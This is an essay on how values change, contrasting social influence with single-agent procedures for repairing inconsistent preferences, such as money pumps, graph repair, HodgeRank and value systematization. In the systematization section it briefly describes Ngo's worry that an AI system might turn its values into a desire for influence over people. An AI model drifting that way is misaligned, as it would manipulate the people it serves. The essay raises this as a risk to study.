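# Why values change mostly through interaction with other agents, and what single-agent models of inconsistency miss

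## What value change is, and what the claim says

Value change is a lasting change in what an agent values, as opposed to a change in its beliefs, circumstances or public behaviour. An agent is anything whose choices can be partly explained by its preferences, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether values really change and how a rational agent should choose if they do. Value change also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the right goals, because a system that serves people's values has to cope when those values change, and its own goals may change too. These researchers usually use the term "value drift" for value change that builds up over time without anyone having chosen the result. The LessWrong forum's entry on *Value drift* applies the term to both people and AI systems.

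One thesis is that agents' values change mainly because of other agents, and that theories which explain or guide value change by repairing one agent's inconsistent preferences therefore miss most of it.

### Preferences, values and inconsistency

A preference ranks one option over another, as when Ruth would rather have beef stew than fish. A value is a lasting standard by which she ranks many options. If she cares about her health, that standard applies to what she eats, whether she takes the stairs and how late she stays up. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If only the order matters, Ruth's numbers for stew, fish and lentils could be 3, 2 and 1 or 30, 20 and 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers also matter, because the agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the act with the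 highest expected utility.

Suppose Ruth prefers stew to fish and fish to lentils, but lentils to stew. Her preferences are inconsistent, meaning that no single ranking or utility function can represent them, because stew would have to rank above itself. The standard complaint is that she will lose money. If she would pay 50 pence for each swap to a dish she prefers, three swaps would take her from stew to lentils to fish and back to stew, leaving her £1.50 poorer.

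Some preferences look cyclic but aren't. *Do I contradict myself?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, quotes AI researcher Steve Omohundro's version of the complaint, in which someone with cyclic preferences among three Californian cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. But a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose has good reason to keep travelling between them. Ruth's preferences form a cycle only if she holds all three on the same occasion, so wanting lentils because she has eaten stew all week doesn't make them cyclic.

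### When Ruth stops eating meat

Suppose Ruth becomes a vegetarian. She may have read that meat is bad for her heart. If she cares about her heart as much as she did before, she has changed a belief and kept her values. Or she may have moved somewhere meat costs twice as much, and would eat it again at the old prices. Or she may have moved in with a vegetarian family and be complying only outwardly, eating as they do but having a burger at lunch when none of them is around.

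But her values may have changed, so that she now thinks an animal's suffering counts against any meal that causes it. Then she turns down the burger even when she is alone, when meat is cheap, and when she hears that it isn't bad for her heart after all. She also starts to have doubts about leather shoes and soap made from animal fat. Researchers could distinguish value change from the other explanations by undoing the suspected cause (the health scare, the price, or the audience) and seeing whether the old behaviour returns. They can rarely do this with real people, which is one reason the evidence on value change is hard to interpret.

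Philosophers draw a related distinction between derived and fundamental preferences. In *Preference Change* (2023), David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli call a preference fundamental if no other preference of yours, together with your beliefs, justifies it. In their example, you are indifferent between two lottery tickets until you learn that the left one is the winner, and then you want the left one. Only a derived preference has changed, because you wanted a winning ticket all along.

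The line is harder to apply to Ruth than to lottery tickets. Say she gave up meat after watching a film shot in a slaughterhouse. If she had always minded animal suffering but didn't know how much of it there was, the film gave her new information. If she already knew the facts and the film made her care about animal suffering, her fundamental preferences changed. An observer who saw only that she watched the film and stopped eating meat couldn't tell which had happened.

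### Why decision theory holds values fixed

Standard decision theory has a rule for changing beliefs but none for changing values. When an agent learns that A is true, it replaces its old probabilities P with Q(·) = P(·|A), the old probabilities conditional on A. The utilities it assigns to outcomes do not change.

A person's preference between two acts can change while her values stay the same, as in Strohmaier and Messerli's example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and being rejected is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. If she puts her chance of acceptance at 0.4, the expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she applies. If she then hears that the university has cut places and lowers her estimate to 0.3, the expected utility becomes 6 − 7 = −1, and she doesn't apply. Her preference flips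 when the chance falls below one third, though she values each outcome as much as before.

Economists have mostly worked the same way. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, describes the standard assumption that preferences are fixed and given from outside, and notes that economists mostly responded to contrary observations by adding inputs to the utility function. If "what my neighbours have" is one of those inputs, a person can want different things as the neighbours get richer while the function stays the same. A fixed utility function can therefore account for some of what looks like other people's influence on values.

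There is also an argument that a rational agent should want to keep its values, which Mateusz Bagiński gives at the start of *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'*, a dialogue with the alignment researcher Nora Ammann. An agent has to judge any proposed change by its current values, and a future self with other aims will usually serve those values less well, so it should refuse, with some exceptions. Two agents in conflict may each do better by moving their preferences closer together than by fighting. An agent may also find that the world does not contain the things its values were about, so that it has to restate them. Bagiński has the impression that people most often discuss the exception involving two or more agents. His remark is about when changing preferences benefits an agent, and it doesn't support the idea that most actual value change comes from others.

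### Ammann's argument from open-endedness

Ammann thinks it is wrong to assume that values are fixed. Her argument is part of *The Value Change Problem*, a set of essays on which changes in people's values AI systems may legitimately cause or prevent. She begins with the fact that real agents are bounded. Their memory and computing power are limited, so they can't start life with a concept of everything the world may contain, and they keep meeting things they had no concept of. An agent has no ranking that includes such a thing, but it still has to act. It must therefore form an evaluation, and its existing values will sometimes permit more than one.

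Meat grown from cells in a vat would make Ruth separate two objections she never had to separate before. She can eat it if she objects to suffering, but perhaps not if she objects to treating animals as food. Her values may not have determined the answer before the question came up.

Ammann objects to the idea that Ruth's values were fixed and that she only had to find an answer she already held. If that were true, every value a person will ever hold would have to be latent in them from the beginning, along with the concepts needed to state it, which is a lot for a finite mind to hold. The dispute is not merely verbal, because Ammann gives a criterion for telling change from unfolding. Ruth's values changed if different experiences could have led her the other way, and they unfolded if only one outcome was ever possible.

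The defender can appeal to a deeper value, saying that Ruth always wanted a clear conscience and vegetarianism turned out to be the way to get one. Ammann objects that one can always find such a value by making it abstract enough. For example, the wish for a clear conscience would have fit Ruth just as well if she had become a butcher.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses a formal model to show how much can change while the deeper ranking stays the same. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. At first each sees only two possibilities, sharing and fighting, and expects to do equally well from either. The conflict looks zero-sum until they reflect, or talk, and notice that the orange can be shared in different ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both do better than by fighting if each gets the right part,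 and worse if each gets the wrong one.

London and Mohseni call this value refinement, and prove that under quite general conditions an agent should expect to gain from it. But in their model the agent has a complete ranking over every finer description from the start, and refinement lets it use more of that ranking. The baker cares about zest just as much at the beginning as at the end. This is at best a borderline case of value change, and very different from Ruth's new concern for animals.

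Ammann's argument supports the conclusion that bounded agents must sometimes form new values. She grants in the dialogue that how often they do so is an empirical question, but she bets that it happens often and throughout life, not only while an agent is growing up. Her argument also doesn't establish where the new evaluation comes from. Ruth could decide what she thinks of vat-grown meat on her own, or she could wait to see what her friends order. The first part of the thesis is that values change more often in the second way, through other people.

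### The causal part and the critical part

The first, causal part of the claim is that other agents cause most value change. Social influence is a change in one agent's values caused by another agent's values, statements or actions. Socialisation is the social influence that a family, school, profession or culture has on those who enter it.

The economist Robin Hanson comes close to the causal part of the claim in *How Do Values Change?*. He considers the view that people have stable deep values and that their shifting surface values are estimates of them. He argues that surface values should then follow roughly a random walk, because the current estimate should already include any change that people can predict. The source people learn from should also be stable, or at least seem to be accumulating information. Hanson thinks people get their surface values more from imitating prestigious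 associates than from learning which outcomes they like. In his view, the behaviour of prestigious people is not stable and doesn't seem to accumulate information, and culture just drifts.

In a later addition he partly retracts this, allowing that a single deep value, a desire for status, might explain the copying. People imitate those of high rank to acquire the marks of rank, and when the marks change, so does their conduct. This is a better rival explanation than Ruth's clear conscience because it can be tested. Someone who adopted a value to gain status should drop it once prestigious people do. If most people behave this way, then much apparent social influence on values changes only derived preferences, and a model of one agent with fixed values can account for it.

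The critical part of the claim concerns models that consider only one agent's inconsistent preferences. niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, for example, proposes procedures for turning inconsistent preferences into consistent ones. Hanson does not support this criticism. He thinks that making one's values consistent over a short span is usually valuable, and objects only to treating a person across long stretches of life as one rational agent. The two-part claim is therefore best treated as a thesis to test, not as Hanson's position.

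Even if values change mostly through interaction with other agents, this gives less support than it seems to for the claim that single-agent models of inconsistency miss most of the change. Suppose a friend asks Ruth why she dotes on her dog and eats pigs, and she gives up pork. The friend caused the change by pointing out an inconsistency, so a single-agent model may describe what followed very well. Suppose instead that a serious illness leaves her caring less about her career. Nobody persuaded her, and she need not have contradicted herself. If most value change resembles the first case, other agents are the main cause, but the criticism of single-agent models is doubtful. If most of it resembles the second, those models miss most value change even though other agents are not the main cause.

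Much also depends on how broadly "because of other agents" is read. New parents often come to care about different things, in large part because of what the baby, another agent, does, but they haven't adopted any of the baby's values. If the claim covers every case in which someone else's actions are among the causes, its causal part is nearly impossible to refute. The claim is more interesting, and more likely to be false, if it is limited to people coming to value what others value or urge them to value.

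### What "mostly" could measure

"Mostly" might refer to differences between people. Some people care a great deal about equality and others hardly at all. We can ask how much of this variation comes from the company they have kept rather than from their genes or private experience. But the answer can leave out causes that everyone shares. If every child in a country learns loyalty from the same textbook, the textbook explains none of the differences in loyalty among them, even if it produced most of their loyalty.

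The claim might instead be about change within one adult life. We would then compare Ruth at 25 with Ruth at 60, and the rival causes would include illness, ageing, work and her own reflection. What her parents taught her before 25 would be part of the starting point, so it wouldn't count as a cause of the change.

Value change might also refer to change in a population across generations, which can happen without any individual changing. In a town of 1,000 adults, say, 50 are vegetarians. Over twenty years 300 adults die, 6 of them vegetarians, and 300 young people come of age, 66 of them vegetarians. The town now has 110 vegetarians, and their share has risen from 5 to 11 per cent although no adult changed their values. This is selection, where values become more or less common because their holders join, leave, multiply or gain power. If the 66 picked up vegetarianism from one another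 at school, social influence still contributed to the rise, but it acted in childhood, where a study of adults would not find it.

On any of these readings, "mostly" also implies that we can divide a change into shares. Ruth might give up meat after a heart attack and a friend's argument, when neither alone would have been enough. There is no good answer to what percentage of the change was due to the friend. We can still ask whether she would have changed without the friend, and experiments give their best evidence on questions of that form.

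The answer may differ across the three readings. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson says that individuals are wary of letting other individuals change their values, while communities freely copy values from prestigious associates. Rigoli's proposal in *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) is a bigger problem for the causal part of the claim. He suggests that when the structure of a society changes, people learn new values through conditioned reinforcement, roughly by coming to value what regularly goes with reward, while imitating other people tends to preserve the old ones. If he is right, imitation could account for much of what children come to value and still slow the change from one generation to the next.

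## How single-agent models represent and repair inconsistent preferences

Most single-agent work on inconsistency checks whether an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The axioms are about lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance, such as a canteen meal that will be stew with probability 0.7 and lentils otherwise.

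Completeness means that for any two lotteries, Ruth either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes stew at least as much as fish, and fish at least as much as lentils, then she likes stew at least as much as lentils. Independence means that mixing the same thing into two options doesn't change which one she prefers, so if she prefers stew to fish, she also prefers an even chance of stew or lentils to an even chance of fish or lentils. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If she ranks stew above fish and fish above lentils, she would swap the fish for a gamble between stew and lentils if stew was almost certain, but not if lentils were. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy all four axioms.

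Completeness is a substantive assumption, because an agent that has to choose between two options may still be unable to rank them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, their preferences are incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

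### The money pump as a reason to be consistent

Ruth lost £1.50 on her cycle of dishes by taking each swap without thinking about the next. Someone who exploits such a cycle is said to use her as a money pump. Foresight can prevent the loss, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose Ruth has stew and knows she will be offered lentils in exchange for her stew, then fish in exchange for her lentils, then stew in exchange for her fish and 50 pence. She can see that she would accept the last offer, so taking the fish would leave her with stew and 50 pence poorer. Because she prefers lentils to that outcome, she takes the lentils, refuses the fish, and pays nothing.

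Gustafsson's answer is to ask for the money first. Ruth again has stew, and this time the waiter offers to let her keep it for 50 pence and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer fish for the stew, and if she refuses that too, he will offer lentils. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers lentils to stew. The middle offer is therefore a choice between fish and lentils, and she would take the fish. That makes the first offer a choice between stew minus 50 pence and fish. If she prefers stew to fish by more than 50 pence, she pays, although she could have kept the stew for nothing by refusing all three offers. In a longer version, the agent pays over a million dollars for what it already had.

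Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the argument for completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down, and this rule never requires it to act against its preferences. Gustafsson would object that an option the agent has turned down is a sunk cost, so only the options still open should count. The dispute also affects his arguments for the other axioms, which assume completeness. The post also distinguishes Gustafsson's conclusion, that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms, from the prediction that advanced AI systems will satisfy them, which writers on AI safety have supported with similar arguments.

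Economists use the money pump to measure how inconsistent a consumer's choices are. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example in which a consumer spends 11 on one basket of goods when another would have cost 8. At different prices, the same consumer spends 9 on the second basket when the first would have cost 7. Each purchase suggests a preference for the more expensive basket, so the consumer appears to prefer each basket to the other. A trader who bought both baskets at the lower prices and sold them to the consumer at the higher ones would pay 15 and receive 20, a profit of 5. But the consumer's tastes may have changed between the two purchases. The calculation treats all the choices as evidence about one set of preferences, so it would count a change of values as an inconsistency.

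Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences constant while the offers come in. His argument gives Ruth a reason to get rid of her cycle, but she needs a separate repair procedure to decide which of the three preferences to give up.

### Repair by the fewest changes

The most detailed repair procedures come from niplav, a pseudonymous writer, in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. niplav wants to describe how agents might become consistent and to prescribe ways for them to do so. For example, an AI assistant might notice that a gambling addict's cyclic preferences keep losing him money he cares about, and correct for them when it works out what he wants. niplav expects capable agents to become more consistent because their designers want predictable behaviour, because they modify themselves to avoid waste, or because other agents keep exploiting their cyclic preferences.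 But the mathematics starts from one agent's preferences alone and doesn't include the designers or exploiters. In a shorter summary, niplav (2023) adds that the axioms were chosen for convenience and that using them doesn't mean endorsing them as the ideal of rationality.

For options without risk, niplav represents preferences as a directed graph, where each point is an option and an arrow from a to b means that the agent prefers a to b. No arrow between two options means the agent hasn't ranked them, and arrows in both directions mean indifference. A consistent graph has exactly one arrow between every two options and no cycles, so it ranks the options from best to worst without ties. With three options there are 512 possible graphs (counting those in which an arrow leads from an option back to itself), and only six are consistent.

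The repair is the consistent graph that takes the fewest changes to reach, where each change adds or removes one arrow. Reversing a preference therefore takes two changes, removing the old arrow and adding its opposite. Suppose Ruth prefers stew to fish, fish to lentils and lentils to stew. She could adopt any of six rankings.

| New ranking | Preferences she reverses | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c over a | 2 |
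| b, c, a | a over b | 2 |
| c, a, b | b over c | 2 |
| a, c, b | b over c, c over a | 4 |
| b, a, c | a over b, c over a | 4 |
| c, b, a | a over b, b over c | 4 |

Three repairs tie at a distance of 2, and each puts a different dish on top. niplav suggests treating tied repairs like voters and combining them using methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many rankings into one. This doesn't help Ruth, because a majority vote over the three rankings recreates her original cycle. Two place stew above fish, two place fish above lentils and two place lentils above stew.

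Ties for the closest repair become more common as the number of options grows. niplav computed the repairs of every graph with up to five options and found an average of 2.6 equally close repairs for three options and 9.4 for five. In a sample of graphs with seven options, the average was 36, and fewer than 4 per cent had a unique repair. These figures give every possible graph equal weight, but most people's preferences are surely more consistent than a random graph. Finding the closest repair is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large graph.

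If Ruth's preferences are already consistent, the procedure does not change them. In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav asks why anyone would change consistent preferences to make them more consistent. This is sensible as advice, but as a prediction it would mean that a consistent meat-eater never becomes a vegetarian unless something first makes her preferences inconsistent.

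### Why repair can't keep everything that was in order

An agent whose preferences are inconsistent overall may still rank some sets of options consistently. In niplav's example, someone ranks all fruit consistently and all dairy products consistently, but not food in general. A good repair should presumably leave the rankings of fruit and dairy alone. niplav makes this precise by considering every set of options in a preference graph that the agent already ranks consistently and to which no other option can be added without introducing an inconsistency. The requirement is that the ranking of each such set should survive in at least one of the repairs.

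niplav proves that no procedure can always meet this requirement without sometimes giving an enormous number of repairs. The proof stacks cycles like Ruth's on top of one another, so that every option in a higher cycle beats every option in a lower one. A consistent patch can contain only one of the three preferences in each cycle, so n cycles contain 3ⁿ patches. A single ranking can keep at most two preferences from each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2ⁿ patches. Preserving them all therefore takes at least (3/2)ⁿ rankings. With ten cycles, which is thirty dishes, that is 59,049 patches, at most 1,024 of them in any one ranking, and so at least 58 rankings. Every further cycle multiplies the minimum by one and a half. Since a procedure has to write out all these rankings, its running time must grow exponentially too.

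This requirement is strict. Even for a single cycle of three preferences, a procedure would have to give at least two answers, because no ranking keeps all three. A weaker condition is that an agent who prefers every hot dish to every sandwich should still do so after the repair. Repair by the fewest changes satisfies this condition, as niplav proves.

### Using the strength of preferences

Ruth's tie arises because an arrow shows which dish she prefers but not by how much. niplav's other main procedure, HodgeRank, takes a graph with a strength on each arrow. It returns a utility for each option and the part of the strengths that no utilities can explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues designed the method, described in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), to combine the ratings of many people, such as film viewers, into one ranking, but niplav applies it to a single agent.

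Say Ruth prefers stew to fish with strength 3, fish to lentils with strength 3, and lentils to stew with strength 1. HodgeRank looks for utilities u whose differences come as close as possible to these strengths, which means minimising

(3 − [u(a) − u(b)])² + (3 − [u(b) − u(c)])² + (1 − [u(c) − u(a)])².

Only differences between utilities matter, so we can make the utilities add up to zero. When the agent has compared every pair, an option's utility is the total strength of its wins minus the total strength of its losses, divided by the number of options. Stew gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, fish gets (3 − 3)/3 = 0, and lentils get (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3. Subtracting the utility differences from the original strengths leaves the same amount on every arrow.

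| Preference | Strength | Utility part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| b over c | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| c over a | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

So HodgeRank ranks stew first, fish second and lentils third, reversing the weakest of the three preferences. The calculation is fast, and the utilities are unique up to adding the same number to each. But they explain very little here, because the cyclic part makes up 49/3 of the total squared strength of 19, or 86 per cent. Jiang and colleagues consider this information as important as the ranking, because a large cyclic part means the data don't support any reasonable overall ranking. If all three of Ruth's preferences had the same strength, every utility would be zero, and the repair would make her indifferent between all three dishes even though she wasn't indifferent between any two.

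Jiang and colleagues also warn that cycles needn't be errors, since even one person can have them by judging options on several criteria. Suppose Ruth cares about taste, health and price. On taste she ranks stew above fish above lentils, on health fish above lentils above stew, and on price lentils above stew above fish. If she prefers the dish in each pair that wins on two of the three criteria, she gets her original cycle. The three tied repairs in the earlier table are then the rankings by taste, by health and by price. To choose among them, she has to decide which criterion matters most, which her preferences between the dishes don't show.

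### Inconsistent preferences over gambles

Both procedures can fail when the options involve risk. Suppose Ruth prefers a 75 per cent chance of stew (and fish otherwise) to a 25 per cent chance of it, which suggests that she likes stew better than fish. But she also prefers a 30 per cent chance of stew to a 70 per cent chance, which suggests the opposite. A single arrow between stew and fish can't record both preferences. Drawing an arrow each way shows the conflict, but not which gambles she prefers to which.

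The Allais paradox causes the same difficulty. In experiments, people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In the first choice, both options include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Replacing that with an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both options gives the second choice. By independence, this replacement should not change which option people prefer, but it reverses their preference.

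niplav considers allowing any relation at all between lotteries. This can represent every inconsistency, but it may take infinitely much information to write down, and niplav found no way of repairing it. So the framework can repair cycles among dishes but has no repair for one of the best-known inconsistencies in human choice.

### Preferences as a field of arrows

When options differ by degrees, it is more natural to put them on a map than to list them. In *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain (2020) use a map with wealth on one axis and security on the other. At each point, they draw an arrow in the direction the agent would like to move, and make it longer the more strongly the agent wants to move that way. If the preferences are consistent, the arrows all point uphill on some landscape whose height is the agent's utility.

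Inconsistency shows up as curl, the tendency of the arrows to go round in circles. Let P be the agent's pull towards more wealth, w, and Q its pull towards more security, s. The curl is ∂Q/∂w − ∂P/∂s, the rate at which the pull towards security grows with wealth minus the rate at which the pull towards wealth grows with security. If the agent's preferences come from a utility function, the two rates are equal, so if more security strengthens the pull towards wealth, more wealth must strengthen the pull towards security to the same degree. Where the rates differ, the agent can follow a loop that seems like an improvement on balance but returns it to where it started.

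Aird and Shovelain also want to infer preferences nobody has observed. Their example is Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. They place the cars on a map by weight and sportiness, fit a field to her four preferences, and use it to predict what she would want if she owned some other car. They acknowledge that many other fields would fit equally well and give different predictions. The predictions also cover only what Alice prefers now, not how her preferences will change.

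To make the preferences consistent, Aird and Shovelain propose splitting the field into a curl-free part and a part that only circulates, then keeping the curl-free part. They hadn't implemented this, and were confident of it only for maps of up to three dimensions. In a comment on their post, Vanessa Kosoy restated the problem for any number of dimensions as finding the utility function whose slopes have the smallest total squared difference from the arrows. HodgeRank does the same for a list of options. The purpose of turning the field into a utility function is to advise or modify an agent. Aird and Shovelain hope to extract a consistent core from human preferences for an AI system to act on, or to adjust an AI system's own preferences as little as possible.

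Linda Linsefors, another commenter, doubts that one should always remove the curl. If the points on the map are states of the world, an agent may reasonably want to travel in a circle or a spiral, as the Bay Area commuter has good reason to keep moving between three cities. Circular preferences are a mistake only if each point represents a whole history of the world, in which case it is unclear what the arrows mean.

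### When the world turns out to contain different things

niplav also considers ontological shifts, in which an agent's model of the world changes while its preferences still refer to the old one. Someone who values the continuation of their own life may read the thought experiments about teleportation and the splitting of persons in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and no longer be sure what "continuation" means. They will probably still care about survival, and will try to carry that value over to their new picture of what a person is.

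niplav's procedure for this needs the old preferences with their strengths, and a table showing how far each old concept turned out to be each new one. It multiplies the old strengths by these shares to get preferences over the new concepts, and then repairs the result. Take Ruth after she has given up meat. Suppose she had only two concepts, harmless food and meat, and preferred harmless food with strength 12. Then she learns about meat grown in vats. She decides that half of what she meant by "harmless food" was vegetables and half was anything like vat-grown meat, and that half of what she meant by "meat" was slaughtered animals and half was, again, anything like vat-grown meat.

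Each new preference has a strength of ½ × ½ × 12 = 3, so she now prefers vegetables to vat-grown meat, vat-grown meat to slaughtered meat, and vegetables to slaughtered meat, all by 3. The order is consistent, but the first two strengths add up to 6, so she should prefer vegetables to slaughtered meat by 6 rather than 3. HodgeRank gives vegetables a utility of 2, vat-grown meat 0 and slaughtered meat −2, with a cyclic remainder of 1.

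Here a new fact about the world leads to new preferences even though Ruth was consistent beforehand, so this model covers more kinds of change than repairing a cycle does. But the result depends mostly on the halves, which are part of the input. Ammann thinks Ruth's old values might leave open whether vat-grown meat counts as harmless, and niplav's procedure starts after she has decided. Peter de Blanc, who introduced the term "ontological crisis" in 2011, had a method that doesn't need such a table. It matches the states in the old and new models by how the agent's actions lead from one state to another, then transfers the old rewards. This works only if the agent knows how its actions work in both models, and de Blanc conceded that it is too slow for large ones.

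niplav also shows by example that with HodgeRank, the result can depend on when the agent makes its repairs. An agent that goes through two shifts and repairs its preferences after each may end up with different preferences from one that waits until the end. Two people could therefore start with the same values, learn the same things in the same order, and still come to disagree.

### Old values as special cases of simpler ones

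Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023), a post on AI risk, describes a kind of value change that needn't begin with a contradiction. An agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ruth might start by caring about her dog, the neighbour's horse and the hedgehogs in the garden, and come to care about every animal that can suffer. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as anyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

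The agent starts with a collection of values and ends up with a smaller one. Ngo thinks agents trade off simplicity against what he calls conservatism, which means preserving their existing values and goals. The change can be drastic. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only when it is useful, and start to lie. Values can also narrow, as when someone who cared about doing good in general comes to care mainly about one cause.

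Ngo mainly wants to predict how values change. He worries that an AI system which values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematise these into a desire for influence over people. But unlike niplav, he has no procedure for reaching a particular answer, because he hasn't defined simplicity or conservatism precisely enough to calculate the trade-off between them. He acknowledges that the idea is very speculative. He also notes that people feel a strong urge to systematise their morals but hardly any to systematise their tastes in food, so any prediction would have to specify which values are likely to be systematised.

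One commenter on the post doubts that agents have a reason to systematise their values. The commenter argues that if you value three things for their own sake and discover a simple value that generates all three, you can use the simple value as a shortcut and keep the originals. Ngo replies that the originals are often too vague to keep. Many people think it is right to divert a runaway trolley by pulling a lever and wrong to stop it by pushing someone onto the track, but also think that using a lever rather than your hands makes no moral difference. He expects a capable agent to notice that this doesn't make sense and correct it. But the agent could correct it by adding an exception, as another commenter suggests, the way chess players learn finer and finer exceptions to their rules. Ngo's prediction therefore depends on agents having a fairly strong preference for simplicity.

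They may get that taste from other people. Another comment on the post cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that educated Westerners are especially inclined to justify their moral judgements in terms of harm, and that they have been socialised to think about morality this way. The commenter suspects that scientific thinking taught people to systematise things, and that they then began to systematise their values too.

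## What a model of one agent leaves out

The wish to be consistent may itself come from other people. The LessWrong post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* suggests, only as a guess, that people came across the simple mathematics of an agent with a fixed utility function and took that agent as a role model for ordinary social reasons, such as wanting to impress their friends. If so, someone who grew up with a different ideal might see no need to repair Ruth's cycle.

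### Missing inputs

A repair procedure cannot represent such influence. In niplav's definition, it is a function f that takes a preference graph G and returns one or more consistent graphs, f(G). Suppose Ruth and her cousin Tom have identical preferences about food, but Ruth lives with butchers and Tom with vegetarians. Since G is the same for both, so is f(G). If they eat differently a year later, the procedure can't explain why.

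The procedure also doesn't change consistent preferences, so it can't explain how a consistent meat-eater becomes a consistent vegetarian. Ontological shifts and systematisation can both change the preferences of a consistent agent. But even systematisation may depend on other agents. *Value systematization* suggests that AI developers might deliberately make a system's values hard to change, because a system whose core parts kept shifting would be unreliable. They might also push the system towards simplicity to help it cope with new tasks. Developers would then partly choose the balance between simplicity and conservatism.

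When several repairs are equally close, the procedure returns all of them without indicating which one the agent will adopt. In the extreme case of an agent with no preferences, every ranking is equally close, so there are 6 repairs for three options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. HodgeRank does give a single answer, but only that the agent is indifferent between all the options. A child who has never thought about which animals are food is in roughly this position, and she probably won't stay indifferent for long, because the people who feed her already have views on the matter.

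Finally, the procedure takes the list of options as given. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Joe Edelman, who works on AI alignment, describes voting and shopping as choosing from a menu, such as a few politicians or the toothpastes on a shelf. Other people usually decide what is on the menu, and a new option can change what someone chooses without changing her values. If a friend introduces Ruth to a lentil curry that she likes better than stew, she may eat less meat while still ranking the old dishes as she did before.

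New options matter more when Ruth's values don't settle what to think of them. In the vat-grown meat example, she began by preferring harmless food to meat with strength 12, and the result of niplav's procedure depended on how she classified vat-grown meat. Other people have an interest in that decision. A company that sells vat-grown meat would like her to count it as harmless food, while a cattle farmer would like her to count it as meat.

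Suppose the company persuades her. Half of what she meant by "harmless food" was then vegetables and half was vat-grown meat, while all of what she meant by "meat" was slaughtered meat. She prefers both vegetables and vat-grown meat to slaughtered meat by ½ × 1 × 12 = 6, and is indifferent between the two. If the farmer persuades her, she prefers vegetables to both kinds of meat by 6. HodgeRank gives these utilities:

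| How Ruth classifies vat-grown meat | Vegetables | Vat-grown meat | Slaughtered meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmless food, half meat | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless food | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Meat | 4 | −2 | −2 |

Ruth prefers harmless food to meat in all three rows, so a defender of fixed values can call this a dispute about classification. But the outcome of the dispute determines whether she is as willing to eat vat-grown meat as she is to eat a carrot, or only as willing as she is to eat a steak.

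### How consistent friends can produce an inconsistent newcomer

Other people can also create the inconsistency that a repair procedure starts from. Suppose Ruth joins three friends who eat together every week. She has no views about the food, so for each pair of dishes she adopts the preference that most of the friends hold.

| Friend | Ranking | Stew over fish | Fish over lentils | Lentils over stew |
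|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | stew, fish, lentils | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | fish, lentils, stew | no | yes | yes |
| Cass | lentils, stew, fish | yes | no | yes |

Each friend's ranking is consistent, but two of the three friends share each preference in Ruth's cycle. She has copied her friends faithfully and ended up with a set of preferences that none of them has. Social choice theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

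We can repair Ruth's preferences with the fewest changes by giving her Ana's, Ben's or Cass's ranking. Which one she settles on could easily depend on whom she likes best or sits next to, and neither fact is in the graph. She might also become consistent without repairing anything. If two more people with Ana's ranking join the table, the majorities are four to one for stew over fish, four to one for fish over lentils, and three to two for stew over lentils. If Ruth keeps copying the majority, she will then have Ana's ranking.

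This example shows that interaction can create an inconsistency, but not that it often does. If each friend had picked one of the six rankings at random, the majorities would have had only a one in eighteen chance of forming a cycle (12 of the 216 possible combinations). Friends tend to have similar tastes, which makes a cycle even less likely. If Ruth had copied one friend's whole ranking, she would have been consistent from the start.

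### Static and asocial preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also criticize the methods developers use to align AI systems. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict their comparisons, and developers train the system to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most alignment methods treat preferences as static (unchanging over time) and asocial (independent of other people's preferences and of social norms). They consider this reasonable for a system that deals with someone briefly and in isolation from the rest of their life, but it is a poor fit for an assistant that helps the same person for years.

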